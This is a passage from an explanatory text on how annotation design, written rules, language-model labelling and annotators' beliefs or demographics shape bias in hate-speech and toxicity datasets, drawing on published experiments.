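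Changing the concept in the definition affected ratings most for "linguistic bias". The average rating was 3.77 when the definition was about loaded word choice, 3.40 when it was about using grammar to shift responsibility, and 2.97 when it was about demeaning labels. Differences for the other kinds of bias were smaller, at about 0.2 or 0.3 points. The extra explanation and examples raised ratings of linguistic bias by 0.26 points and had no clear effect on the other three. So the concept a definition describes seems to affect ratings more than how fully it is explained, at least when the added examples illustrate the same concept.

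People give different ratings when they are looking for different things, but datasets often use one name for all of them. Wessel and colleagues cite a review of 115 media bias datasets, most of which relied on varying and often unstated definitions. A team that combines two "linguistic bias" datasets to get more training data may therefore be mixing two categories. Individual labels were unreliable even when people shared a definition. Krippendorff's alpha among them was 0.39 overall and only 0.11 for gender bias.

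### Screens, question order and neighbouring texts

Two teams with identical definitions can still get different labels if they present the task differently. Survey researchers have studied such effects for decades and found, for instance, that people answer a question about cigarette advertising differently depending on whether it uses "forbid" or "allow".

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights*, tested whether the same happens in annotation. Slides by the same team, *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (2022), describe the design, in which 1,007 crowdworkers labelled the same 20 tweets in one of three formats:

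- Annotators who chose between "hate speech", "offensive language" and "neither" on one screen labelled 41.3% of tweets hate speech.
- In the second format, annotators first decided whether a tweet was hate speech, and only those who said no went on to a question about offensive language. They labelled 46.6% hate speech.
- In the third, they first decided whether it was offensive, and only those who said yes went on to the question about hate speech. They labelled 39.3% hate speech.

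This looks like an effect of question order, but the formats also differed in how many clicks each answer required. Saying yes to the first question saved a click in the second format, and saying no saved one in the third. Both shifts were toward the answer that saved a click. The share of tweets that received neither label also fits this explanation, at 18% or 19% in the first two formats and 27% in the third. The experiment can't separate the two causes, but a team can avoid the difference in effort by making every answer require the same number of clicks.

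The order of the tweets had a larger effect. Annotators labelled a group of tweets of middling severity as hate speech 51% of the time after seeing milder tweets, and 33% after seeing worse ones. A moderation queue sorted by severity would build this contrast effect into the labels. Shuffling the texts separately for each annotator turns most of the effect into random error, though annotators still compare the texts they see.

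In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) ran a larger follow-up experiment in which every annotator answered both questions about every tweet, so annotators could not save work by choosing an answer that skipped a question. They recruited 917 crowdworkers in the United States and assigned each to one of five screen layouts. Three annotators labelled each of 3,000 tweets in every layout, using the same definitions.

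| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| A: both categories on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B: two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C: two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D: up to 50 tweets for hate speech, then the same tweets for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| E: up to 50 tweets for offensive language, then the same tweets for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

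Layout D produced a quarter more hate speech labels than layout A from the same tweets. Layout A gave the lowest share of both categories, and Kern and colleagues suspect it is the most common in practice because it needs the fewest clicks. With layout A, annotators may have ticked one box and moved on, or seeing both categories together may have made them concentrate on how the categories differ. The experiment did not include a version of layout A with the boxes in the opposite order, which would have helped to distinguish these explanations. In layouts D and E, each category received fewer labels when it came in the second pass, perhaps because annotators were tired.

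The researchers then trained a separate model, using the language model BERT, on the labels from each layout, with 2,250 tweets for training and 750 for testing, and averaged the results of ten runs. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on texts that have a given label and its accuracy on texts that don't. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.772 to 0.802 for offensive language and from 0.681 to 0.704 for hate speech when the test labels came from all five layouts together. The model trained on layout A was the worst at detecting offensive language. For hate speech, the model trained on layout E needed more examples than the others to perform acceptably.

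The models' predictions differed less than the labels did. For hate speech, alpha was 0.48 to 0.60 between the majority labels from any two layouts, and 0.75 to 0.84 between the predictions of any two models. Each layout had different annotators, with three per tweet, so much of the disagreement between the labels was probably random error, which training averaged out.

Kern and colleagues found that models had no advantage on test labels from the layout they were trained on, although a model that had learned that layout's effects should have scored best there. One possible reason is that a shift of a few percentage points changes the decision only on texts close to the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a layout that raises the probability of a hate speech label from 0.47 to 0.52 changes the tweet's category, but a rise from 0.20 to 0.25 does not. The models for offensive language did score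 worse on test labels from layout D than on those from layout E, whichever layout they were trained on. A team that redesigns its labelling screen between two tests could therefore mistake a change in the labels for a change in the classifier.

Kern and colleagues did not know whether language models would also be sensitive to task design. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, have since had seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Llama 4, label the same 3,000 tweets under 12 task designs with identical definitions. The designs varied whether the model labelled the two categories together, whether it saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence. A model's labels were very similar when it repeated a design, with a median kappa of 0.91, but the median fell to 0.76 when the design changed. Across all models and designs, the share of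 tweets labelled hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%.

Tests on people don't predict how a task's design will affect a model's labels. Asking about both categories together lowered the share of offensive-language labels by 6.0 percentage points among the human annotators but raised it by 2.7 points among the models. Wording can also change a model's output. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), rearranging a prompt's clauses without changing its meaning shifted the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings.

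Reiter and colleagues also calculated how this variation affects an estimate of how common offensive language is. With 3,000 tweets, sampling error alone gives a margin of 1.5 percentage points either way. Including the variation between runs, designs and models widens the margin to 12.8 points. Labelling more tweets with one design would reduce only the sampling error. The researchers didn't train classifiers on these labels, so they don't know how much of the variation would carry over into one trained on them.

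### Testing the task before labelling begins

The team should first record the reference standard in writing, since the question to annotators depends on it. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Bhandari, 2023) gives the example of researchers who want a range of opinions on hostility towards sexual minorities. They might ask, "In your opinion, do you consider this text hateful towards sexual minorities?" For a moderation system, they would instead write precise rules that take account of local hate speech law, and add model answers for borderline cases. Going by the control group in Röttger and colleagues' experiment, deleting "in your opinion" would not be enough.

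The next step is a pilot on a small number of texts. For *EvidenceOutcomes* (2025), a dataset about the results of clinical trials, annotators worked through batches of 10, 30 and 92 abstracts, comparing their answers and refining the guidelines after each batch. This suits a prescriptive task, but in a descriptive task it would gradually lead annotators to abandon their own views. Researchers running a descriptive task should instead use the pilot to find annotators who misunderstood the question, and leave other disagreements alone.

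A pilot can also show that the categories don't work. In *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026) examined a scheme for sorting sentences in sales documents by the kind of benefit they promise, such as efficiency, user experience or safety. Each sentence was supposed to fit only one category. The researchers broke the categories into nine yes-or-no criteria and had five language models apply them to 4,699 sentences. Among the sentences that fitted any category, 44.6% fitted at least two. A criterion counted as met if just one of the five models answered yes, which is a lenient test, but the main overlaps remained under stricter ones. Five human experts also disagreed most often over whether a sentence belonged under efficiency or user experience, the two categories that overlapped most in the models' answers.

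How to fix inconsistent labels depends on what causes them. One criterion was whether a sentence stated a "mandatory" requirement, but it didn't specify whether this meant legally, contractually or operationally necessary. A clearer definition would help there. But a sentence about both speed and ease of use belongs in two categories however carefully the team defines them, so the team has to let annotators choose both or write a rule for which one takes priority.

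Once the categories hold up, the team can compare two or more reasonable versions of the task by assigning annotators to them at random. Reiter and colleagues recommend at least two designs for language models, tested on the same texts and with each model the team might use. A small pilot is unlikely to detect differences of the size that Kern and colleagues found. If about 30% of texts belong to the category and each version collects *n* independent labels, the standard error of the difference between the two shares is

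√(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / *n*)

With 100 labels per version, this is about 6.5 percentage points, almost as large as the gap between layouts A and D for hate speech. A team would need about 730 labels per version for an 80% chance of detecting that gap. Using the same texts in both versions reduces the number needed, and collecting many labels from each annotator increases it.

If the versions give different results, the comparison alone doesn't show which is better. In a prescriptive task, the people responsible for the policy can label a sample themselves, and the team can keep the version that best matches their labels. This check isn't available for a descriptive task, because no layout is neutral. Kern and colleagues suggest varying the task structure within a dataset, so that the quirks of one design don't affect all the labels.

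Finally, the team should store the version of the guidelines and the layout with every label. If a language model does the labelling, the team should also record the exact model, prompt and settings. Published research often leaves such details out. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to examine reports of 2,667 annotation tasks in papers from 2018 to 2025. Researchers reported how they recruited annotators for 90.4% of the tasks, but released the guidelines for only 34.1% and mentioned training annotators for 18.7%. Some may have trained their annotators without reporting it, but when these details are missing, a reader can't tell whether a strange label came from the annotator or the guidelines.

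Version numbers matter within a project too, because guidelines change as annotators meet new cases. In *PrionNER* (2026), a dataset of medical texts about prion diseases, annotators did not mark "brain" as an anatomical location at first, but did under the final guidelines. Without a record of the change, the early labels would look like mistakes. *EvidenceOutcomes* named its guidelines "version 1" after the pilot and "version 2" after three later changes, then revised 500 abstracts to match.

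## Turning judgement into written rules: whether bias shrinks or moves

A team that finds bias in its annotators' labels often responds by writing a more detailed definition of the category. The argument for written rules has three premises: annotators who follow a rule treat every comment alike, whoever wrote it; outsiders can read the rule and object to it, which they can't do with an annotator's private impression; and a team that finds a fault in the rule can correct it for every later label. If all three hold, labels that follow a written rule should be less biased than labels based on unaided judgement.

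### Applying, inspecting and correcting a rule

There is some evidence that written rules help annotators agree. Hou (2024), in *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity*, wrote a rule under which a tweet is toxic only if it is aimed at other people and is at least mildly aggressive. Two linguistics students trained on the rule labelled 400 tweets and reached a kappa of 0.75. Two other students, who decided for themselves whether each tweet was toxic or offensive, reached 0.52. With two people in each group and only one group trained, the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the rule itself.

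But a rule produces consistent labels only if annotators interpret its wording the same way. Hou's annotators agreed closely on aggression (kappa 0.84), which they scored with the help of a list of insults, swear words and turns of phrase. They agreed less on whether a tweet was aimed at someone (0.59). To meet that criterion, a tweet must contain a "you", a name or some other clear reference that signals an attack or criticism. A friendly message to "you" that contains a reclaimed slur gets a point for aggression, so its label depends on whether the annotator thinks the "you" signals an attack, which is the judgement the rule was supposed to replace.

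A vaguer rule may not make annotators more consistent, as Röttger and colleagues found with their one-sentence definition. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) asked 56 people about 20 tweets on the refugee crisis in Europe. Some saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct above every tweet and others saw no definition. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was between 0.18 and 0.29, and the definition did not consistently raise it. But people who saw the definition would have banned 32.6% of the tweets on average, compared with 17.6% for the others.

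The second premise, that people can inspect a rule, is the strongest of the three. Anyone who reads Hou's rule can work out that it probably wouldn't label the reply "Whatever you say, boss" as toxic, because the guidelines treat ironic remarks as only implicitly about other people. A reader can also find a gap in the scoring. Irony adds half a point for aggression, but the scale defines levels only for scores of 0, 1 and above 1, so a remark whose only sign of aggression is irony scores 0.5 and doesn't fit any level.

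Inspecting the rule shows whose view it contains, but it still contains someone's view. Ana and Ben disagreed about the reply to "boss", and Hou's rule matches Ben's judgement on this and most other sarcastic replies. The label now depends on Hou rather than on which annotators happened to see the comment. If the site forbids mockery, the bias has moved from some of the annotators to Hou, and it affects every label.

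The published text may also be only part of the rule that annotators followed. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) describe a codebook (the social scientist's term for annotation guidelines) that sorts statements about European summits by whether the speaker claims credit, shares it, shifts blame or just describes the outcome. The original coders reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training, while independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. The original coders had probably settled some distinctions in discussion and never written them down, so an outsider who read the codebook could not have objected to them.

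As for correction, Tai and Li propose a procedure. A language model applies the codebook to texts that already have reference labels, and a researcher looks for the categories where the two differ most. The researcher then reads five to ten of the disputed texts and chooses between four explanations:

- The model misapplied a clear rule.
- The reference label is wrong or inconsistent.
- The rule is incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory.
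- Nobody can settle the case without a new decision about what the category means.

Only the third leads to a rewrite, which the researcher then tests on new texts. In both codebooks that Tai and Li tried, the rewrites reduced the errors they were meant to fix, though some helped one language model but not another.

This is a good way to repair wording, but it relies on disagreement to find problems, and a wrong rule may not cause any. Suppose the site's rule is that any comment with a swear word is offensive, and the people who made the reference labels agree with it. Suppose also that 30% of harmless comments in one dialect contain a swear word, compared with 10% in another. Annotators who apply the rule perfectly will wrongly flag all of these comments. Their kappa will be 1, so the audit would find nothing to correct.

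### Feature checklists

Hou's rule is a checklist. Annotators report which features a text has, and a formula turns their answers into a label. Whoever chooses the features and the formula has most of the discretion, and annotators use their own judgement only where the wording is vague. The approach assumes that the formula, applied to the reported features, will give the same label as people who judge directly whether the text breaks the rule.

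In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption. They invented four codes of conduct, covering dress, school meals, dogs in flats and online comments. Each code prohibited three features. A comment broke the guidelines if it was threatening, obscene, or negative about a sensitive characteristic such as race or religion. The researchers chose 2,000 photographs or comments for each code and collected labels from 20 crowdworkers per item in each condition.

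In the feature-label condition, workers never saw the rule. They answered yes or no for each of the three features, and the researchers counted a violation if a worker said yes to any of them. In the violation-label condition, workers read the rule, judged whether the item broke it, and then marked which features justified their answer.

The two conditions should have given the same results, but feature labels produced more violations under all four codes. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. Comments were the only text setting, and 3.5% of them received significantly different labels in the two conditions, compared with 37.8% of meals. With 20 labels per condition, though, only a large difference would be significant for a single comment.

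Part of the excess may come from the formula. If an item has none of the three features and a worker wrongly ticks each one 5% of the time, the chance of at least one tick is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14

Workers reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often when they weren't judging a violation, so the difference can't be due only to the fact that a worker who makes one overall judgement has just one chance to make a mistake. Lack of context alone doesn't explain it either. In a third condition, the researchers told workers what the features were for, for example to judge whether a comment was "respectful", and the results still differed from the violation labels. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a "yes" amounts to an accusation.

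The difference carried over into trained models. The researchers trained one model on each set of labels and tested both against violation labels. Models trained on feature labels were less accurate and produced more false positives. Using feature labels reduced accuracy about as much as replacing 20% to 40% of the training labels with noise, or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For comments, switching a small language model from feature labels to violation labels raised its accuracy by 5.5%, while replacing it with a larger model raised accuracy by 2.1%. The comment models varied considerably between training runs, so the result for comments is less certain than the others.

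Calling the checklist biased assumes that direct judgement is the right reference standard. Balagopalan and colleagues choose it because such systems are usually meant to reproduce human decisions about violations. Site operators who want their rule applied literally could instead say that the direct judges were too lenient. The experiment shows that labels from the two methods are not interchangeable. The gaps would probably be smaller in an ordinary stream of comments, because every item in the experiment arguably had at least one of the features.

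The paper calls its feature condition "descriptive", which is easy to confuse with the descriptive annotation of Röttger and colleagues, in which people give their own opinions. By Balagopalan and colleagues' definition, both of Röttger's approaches are descriptive, because even in the prescriptive one, annotators judge whether a post meets the criteria for hate speech, not whether it breaks a rule.

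### Labelling functions

A team can also write its rules as code. A labelling function is a short program that assigns a text to a category or abstains. Snorkel, a system developed at Stanford University, runs many labelling functions over unlabelled texts, estimates how reliable each one is and combines their outputs into soft labels. The team then trains a classifier on these labels.

Suppose the news site writes two functions. The first votes "offensive" when a comment contains a swear word, and the second votes "not offensive" when it contains "lol". They conflict over "lol, damn right". Assume that the first function is right 70% of the time and the second 80%, that they make mistakes independently, and that the two categories are equally common. The odds that the comment is offensive are then

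(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.2 / 0.8) ≈ 0.58

which gives a soft label of 0.37. If the second function were right only 60% of the time, the odds would be 1.56 and the label 0.61. The comment's label therefore depends on how reliable each function appears to be.

Snorkel can estimate reliability without any correct answers, by looking at how often the functions agree. The principle is easiest to see with three functions that always vote and make independent mistakes. Let *a_i* be twice function *i*'s accuracy minus 1, and let *c_ij* be twice the rate at which functions *i* and *j* agree, minus 1. Then *c_ij* = *a_i* · *a_j*, and so

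*a*₁ = √(*c*₁₂ · *c*₁₃ / *c*₂₃)

Suppose the first two functions are lists of swear words that largely overlap. They agree with each other on 90% of comments, and each agrees with the third function on 60%. The formula gives *a*₁ = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 0.2) ≈ 0.89, which is an estimated accuracy of about 95% for each list, compared with 61% for the third function. Both lists would get the same high estimate even if they wrongly flagged every reclaimed slur, because the formula treats their agreement as evidence that they are right. More elaborate methods can allow for related functions, but a person or a program first has to identify that they are related.

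Most of the discretion here belongs to the people who write the functions, and they need not be engineers. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024), 37 people with no programming experience built their own filters for YouTube comments in three ways: labelling examples, writing rules and prompting a language model. A rule might remove comments that contained both a word for an attack and a word for politics, unless they mentioned gun rights. Each participant had already labelled 100 comments as the test set, so their rules were tested against their own judgements. Other judgements still entered the process, because a language model suggested extra phrases for the rules and the researchers used Perspective's scores to pick comments so that about half would be toxic.

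### Reasons and cited guidelines

Checklists and labelling functions fix the reasons for a label in advance. A team can instead ask annotators to give a reason for each label, in their own words or by citing a guideline. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues, 2024) describes a strict version in which annotators cite the guidelines that fit a text but never see the categories. The researchers then use a fixed table to convert the guidelines to categories. If annotators could see the categories, they might pick one first and then look for a guideline to justify it.

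Two pairs of annotators tried out 12 guidelines for deciding whether a sentence in a news article is subjective. One pair assigned categories in the usual way and said they consulted the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences. The other pair cited guidelines, and the two annotators cited different ones for 115 of the 200 sentences, but in 66 of those cases both choices led to the same category. A dataset that stored only categories would have recorded those 66 as agreement. Citing guidelines took about 150 minutes per 100 sentences, compared with 60 for the usual method, and didn't produce more consistent categories.

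If the record shows that annotators cite the guideline on insults mostly for comments in one dialect, the team knows to examine that guideline. The same check works on models. Ruggeri and colleagues trained a model to match comments with guidelines on sexism. It put 3,461 of 4,000 comments in the right category but chose the wrong guideline for 423 of those.

Annotators still decide which guideline fits a text, but the person who writes the conversion table decides which label each guideline leads to. A site that stops treating mockery as offensive can change one line of the table without annotating its data again, as long as the guidelines already separate mockery from other insults.

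### A policy that a language model reads

The fourth approach removes annotators from individual decisions. An operator writes a policy, and a language model uses it to label each text. The operator can change the policy without collecting new labels, which makes this the most direct attempt to put all the discretion in one document.

In October 2025 OpenAI released two open models designed to label text according to a written policy. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which a model received several policies at once and passed only if it labelled a text correctly under every one. The larger model passed on 46.3% of texts, compared with 43.2% for the much bigger GPT-5-thinking. The test is harsh because errors add up across policies. With five policies, a model that was right 86% of the time on each, independently,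 would pass on only 47% of texts. OpenAI also acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, and that the model's written reasoning may include language that doesn't reflect the policy it was given.

Newer systems take the idea further. *Shieldstral* (2026) presents a small model that treats any policy as a yes-or-no question about a text or image. The model in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) can apply a custom policy and list the categories that a text violates. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) found that a classifier trained to apply one policy can still beat such systems on that policy. They measured F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of violations caught. Their classifier scored about 89% on both users' requests and AI assistants' replies. Gpt-oss-safeguard and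 Shieldstral, given the same policy in their prompts, scored more than 10 points lower.

Reflection, which developed Iris, wrote both the policy and the test, which favours its own system. Iris learned from yes-or-no labels supplied by language models. These labels matched the majority of three human annotators on 88% of requests and 83% of replies. Iris was more accurate in the comparison, but those judgements are now part of the classifier, and a team would have to retrain it to apply a new policy.

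Specialised models did less well in an outside test. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky under the network's policy and had a range of models do the same. The researchers judged 2.7% of 1,000 randomly chosen posts unsafe. Shieldstral flagged 34.2% of them, although it had Bluesky's full policy. The general-purpose model Gemini 3.5 did best, with an F1 of 0.60, while Bluesky's own moderation service scored 0.22. These scores are based on only about 27 unsafe posts.

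Models flagged the most posts when they had only the names and short descriptions of the categories, and roughly half as many once they had specific rules and exceptions. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators use, so the researchers took the detailed rules in the test's "Bluesky policy" from Hive, a company that automates some of Bluesky's labels.

Even a detailed policy left room for interpretation. When Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 labelled a post differently, they also tended to cite different rules. For example, Gemma would cite the definition of rudeness where Qwen cited an exception. Two of the researchers then judged which model had made the better decision in each case, but their agreement was low, with a kappa of only 0.27. The policy's author had left those cases open, so the label depended on which model was used.

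A model may also rely on what a category's name usually means instead of the definition supplied. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, extended a test from *Codebook LLMs* (2024) by swapping definitions between categories, so that the definition of a march might appear under "rally". On news reports of protests, the model Mistral-7B followed the swapped definitions for 10.8% of texts and kept to the original categories for 55.8%. Further training on human labels made the models rely more on the original meanings in every case and rarely made them follow the definitions more closely.

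Mistral-7B is a small model from 2023, and swapped definitions are so odd that ignoring them may be sensible. The result still matters to a site that uses "offensive" in an unusual sense, because a model could score well on ordinary comments without applying the site's definition. Tai and Li suggest checking for this by replacing the category names with codes such as L001 and seeing whether the labels change. Mishra and colleagues found that models followed new definitions much more often when the examples in the prompt had been relabelled to match, so a team that rewrites a definition should also update its examples.

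Sometimes a model writes the rule as well. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), GPT-5.5 drafted parts of the codebook from a published article, including a definition of the category in no more than ten words. The person who approves such a draft is responsible for it, but may not have considered the distinctions it leaves out.

### A test for whether bias has shrunk or moved

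A rise in agreement doesn't show whether a particular rule has reduced bias, because agreement can rise either way. To find out, a team can compare annotators' errors for each group with and without the rule. It first settles on a reference standard and uses it to label texts from each group, without applying the new rule. It then randomly assigns annotators to work with or without the rule and counts their errors against those labels. If the team used the rule to produce the reference labels, errors would fall whatever the rule was.

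Take the two dialects from the swear-word example, and suppose that annotators wrongly flag 30% of harmless comments in dialect A and 10% in dialect B before there is any rule. Three different rules might then give these results:

| | Wrongly flagged, dialect A | Wrongly flagged, dialect B | What happened to the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 30% | 10% | |
| First rule | 12% | 8% | Shrank |
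| Second rule | 30% | 10% | Moved from the annotators into the rule |
| Third rule | 10% | 30% | Moved from one group to the other |

Agreement could rise under all three. The team should make the same comparison for offensive comments that annotators miss, because a rule can lower false positives in a dialect by catching less abuse. The team also needs enough texts. With 200 harmless comments per dialect and one label for each in each condition, the change in the gap has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect the first rule's narrowing of the gap from 20 points to 4, but not an improvement of 5 points.

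An experiment on school grading comes close to this design. Quinn (2020), in *Experimental Evidence on Teachers' Racial Bias in Student Evaluation*, asked 1,549 American teachers to assess a short piece of writing by a seven- or eight-year-old. Half of them read a version in which the child mentioned a brother called Dashawn, to suggest a Black author, and the others read the same text with a brother called Connor, to suggest a white author. The teachers first rated the writing without criteria, on a scale from far below to far above grade level. According to Education Next's *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading*, about 35% put the "Connor" version at grade level or above, 4.7 percentage points more than for the "Dashawn" version. The teachers then used a rubric that described how well the writer recounted an event. About 37% gave each version one of the top two ratings, and the gap disappeared.

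This is evidence that specific criteria can reduce bias in how people apply a standard. It is limited even as a study of grading, because the rubric always came second, had four levels where the first scale had seven, and asked about something narrower. More importantly for classifiers, both groups of teachers read the same text. Any rule that depends only on the words will treat identical texts identically, so the design can't detect bias in the rule itself, such as a rubric that takes marks off for the grammar of African American English.

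Studies of text classifiers have so far made only parts of this comparison. Hou measured agreement, but not errors for each group. Majumdar and colleagues explicitly left group bias for later work. Balagopalan and colleagues made a preliminary check on comments that mentioned men or women. Models trained on feature labels and models trained on violation labels differed in how often they predicted a violation, by 13.5% for comments mentioning men and 14.6% for those mentioning women. Switching to a checklist thus changed the rate of predicted violations almost equally for the two groups, but these figures do not measure errors.

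## Choosing annotators: crowdworkers, affected groups and domain experts

Whom a team should recruit depends on its reference standard. Labels that are supposed to match readers' views should come from people who resemble those readers. Labels that enforce a written policy can come from anyone who understands both the policy and the texts, so the team doesn't need a cross-section of the public. If the category involves a checkable fact, the team needs people in a position to know it. In practice, many teams hire whichever crowdworkers accept the job, and those workers' beliefs can strongly affect the labels.

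### What annotators believe

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) measured how far toxicity ratings depend on the rater. In the first of two studies, 641 crowdworkers in the United States rated how offensive and how racist they found the same 15 posts. Five posts were anti-Black, such as "Where is white history month?" Five were in African American English (AAE), and five contained swear words but attacked no group. The participants then filled in questionnaires about their attitudes. One, a racist-beliefs scale taken from an established questionnaire, measured denial of racial inequality and resentment of racial minorities.

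The table gives the correlation between some of these attitudes and people's average ratings of the anti-Black posts.

| Annotator's attitude | Rated offensive | Rated racist |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Belief in unrestricted speech | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Altruism | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 |

With a correlation of −0.51, scores on the racist-beliefs scale account for about a quarter of the variation in how offensive people found these posts. Suppose half of all annotators would rate the posts above a given cut-off for offensiveness. If scores and ratings follow normal distributions, only about 28% of annotators one standard deviation above average on the scale would rate them that high, compared with 72% of those one standard deviation below. Majority votes in these two groups would give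 opposite labels, although about 28% of each group would disagree with its majority.

Race mattered much less, accounting for only about 1% of the variation between people's ratings. On average, Black participants rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white participants rated them 3.59.

The other posts produced weaker results. People with traditional values found the swearing more offensive (a correlation of 0.25). For the AAE posts, scores on the racist-beliefs scale correlated only 0.09 with ratings of racism, and no attitude significantly predicted ratings of offensiveness. Black and white annotators did not differ significantly on the AAE posts either, which surprised the researchers. Recruiting Black annotators may therefore not be enough to remove the dialect bias that earlier studies found. Sap and colleagues suggest including people who speak AAE, or who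 know that its characteristic words aren't inherently toxic.

Fifteen hand-picked posts don't represent a real dataset well, so in the second study 173 annotators rated 571 posts from existing collections. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black workers rated each post. Annotators with higher racist-beliefs scores again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings. This time, conservatives rated the AAE posts as significantly more offensive and more racist than liberals did. Both studies asked annotators for their own opinions, and detailed guidelines might have narrowed these differences.

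Sap and colleagues also compared the annotators' ratings in the second study with scores from Perspective API. On anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who were above average in racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with the ratings of those below average. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.056), and the researchers call the comparison a pilot. On AAE posts, the scores correlated more strongly with the ratings of annotators who believe in "correct" English than with those of other annotators, and that difference was significant.

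The researchers take the first result to suggest that Perspective underestimates the toxicity of anti-Black posts, much as annotators with racist beliefs do, but a correlation doesn't measure whether scores are too low. Subtracting 0.3 from every Perspective score would make the service far more lenient and leave both correlations unchanged. The gap between the correlations may also arise because annotators with low racist-beliefs scores rated nearly every anti-Black post as very racist. Their ratings would then vary little and correlate weakly with almost anything.

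Few people can now check. Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw stopped accepting new requests for access after February.

### Group averages and individual annotators

Teams rarely know what annotators believe about race, but they can often ask for their age, gender or education. How well those details substitute for beliefs depends on how well they predict a person's labels.

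Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* with 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 annotators. Their basic model had a separate output for each annotator, learned from that person's labels. A second version added a component shared by everyone in the same demographic group, such as all women or all people aged 25 to 34. A third version kept the group sizes but assigned people to those groups at random.

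The second version did not beat the other two for gender, age, education or sexual orientation, so demographics did not help. On women's labels, for example, the basic model had an average F1 of 62.2, the model with real groups 62.3 and the model with shuffled groups 62.4. The title refers to the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. White annotators may be more likely on average to call AAE toxic, but we can infer little from that about any particular white annotator.

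This experiment was a hard test of whether demographics help, because the model could already learn from about 22 labels per person, whereas a team recruiting annotators has none. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) therefore included annotators whose labels were not in the training data. They trained Llama 3 on five tasks, including offensiveness, politeness and sentiment, with 147,297 labels from 2,614 people. Some versions of the model received only the text, some also received the annotator's identification number, and some received the text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education.

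For annotators who also appeared in the training data, demographics improved the predictions, and identification numbers improved them much more. For new annotators, demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone. Most of the improvement from demographics came from annotators with a unique combination of characteristics, rather than those who shared a common one. The model had apparently used "Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree" to identify one person, without learning anything about such women in general.

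But Orlikowski and colleagues point out that Fleisig and colleagues found the opposite in 2023, with demographics improving predictions and identification numbers making them worse. In both of Orlikowski's studies, all the annotators were from the United States and the categories were broad, such as toxicity. Demographics seem to matter more when a text is about the annotator's own group. Both papers cite Goyal and colleagues, who found this for LGBTQ annotators and homophobic content.

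These results do not make quotas pointless, because a quota has a different job. It corrects the average of a pool, which doesn't require anyone to predict individuals. With two groups, the error from a lopsided pool is

(group A's share of the labels − its share of the population) × (*p_A* − *p_B*)

where *p_A* and *p_B* are the fractions of each group that would apply the label. Suppose 55% of group A and 45% of group B object to a comment, and group A makes up half the population but supplies 90% of the labels. The error is 0.4 × 0.1, or 4 percentage points. With the fractions of 70% and 10% used earlier, the same pool would be wrong by 24 points. A team building a filter for homophobic abuse should therefore probably set a quota for sexual orientation before it worries about education.

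Quotas also need to include enough people from each group. Suppose members of a group differ in how often they flag comments, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The average of two members will typically miss the group's true average by about 11 points, however many comments each of them labels, while the average of 20 members will typically miss it by about 3.

Labelling can vary more within a demographic group than between groups. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) compared 1,481 people's sentiment labels with the majority's. Agreement, measured by kappa, averaged 0.42 for White annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators. The difference was statistically significant, but the standard deviation within each group was about 0.26, five times as large.

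A demographic quota may also leave relevant attitudes unbalanced. Sap and colleagues screened their 641 participants for racial and political diversity, but 59% were liberal and 29% conservative. With a short attitude questionnaire, like the one-question versions in their second study, a team could at least see what attitudes its annotators hold.

### What domain experts notice

Some texts have meanings that most readers miss, whatever their beliefs. In *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion*, Frey, Patton and colleagues (2018) hired two formerly gang-involved young men in Chicago to interpret tweets by young people with gang connections. They aimed to detect expressions of aggression and grief so that violence-prevention workers could step in.

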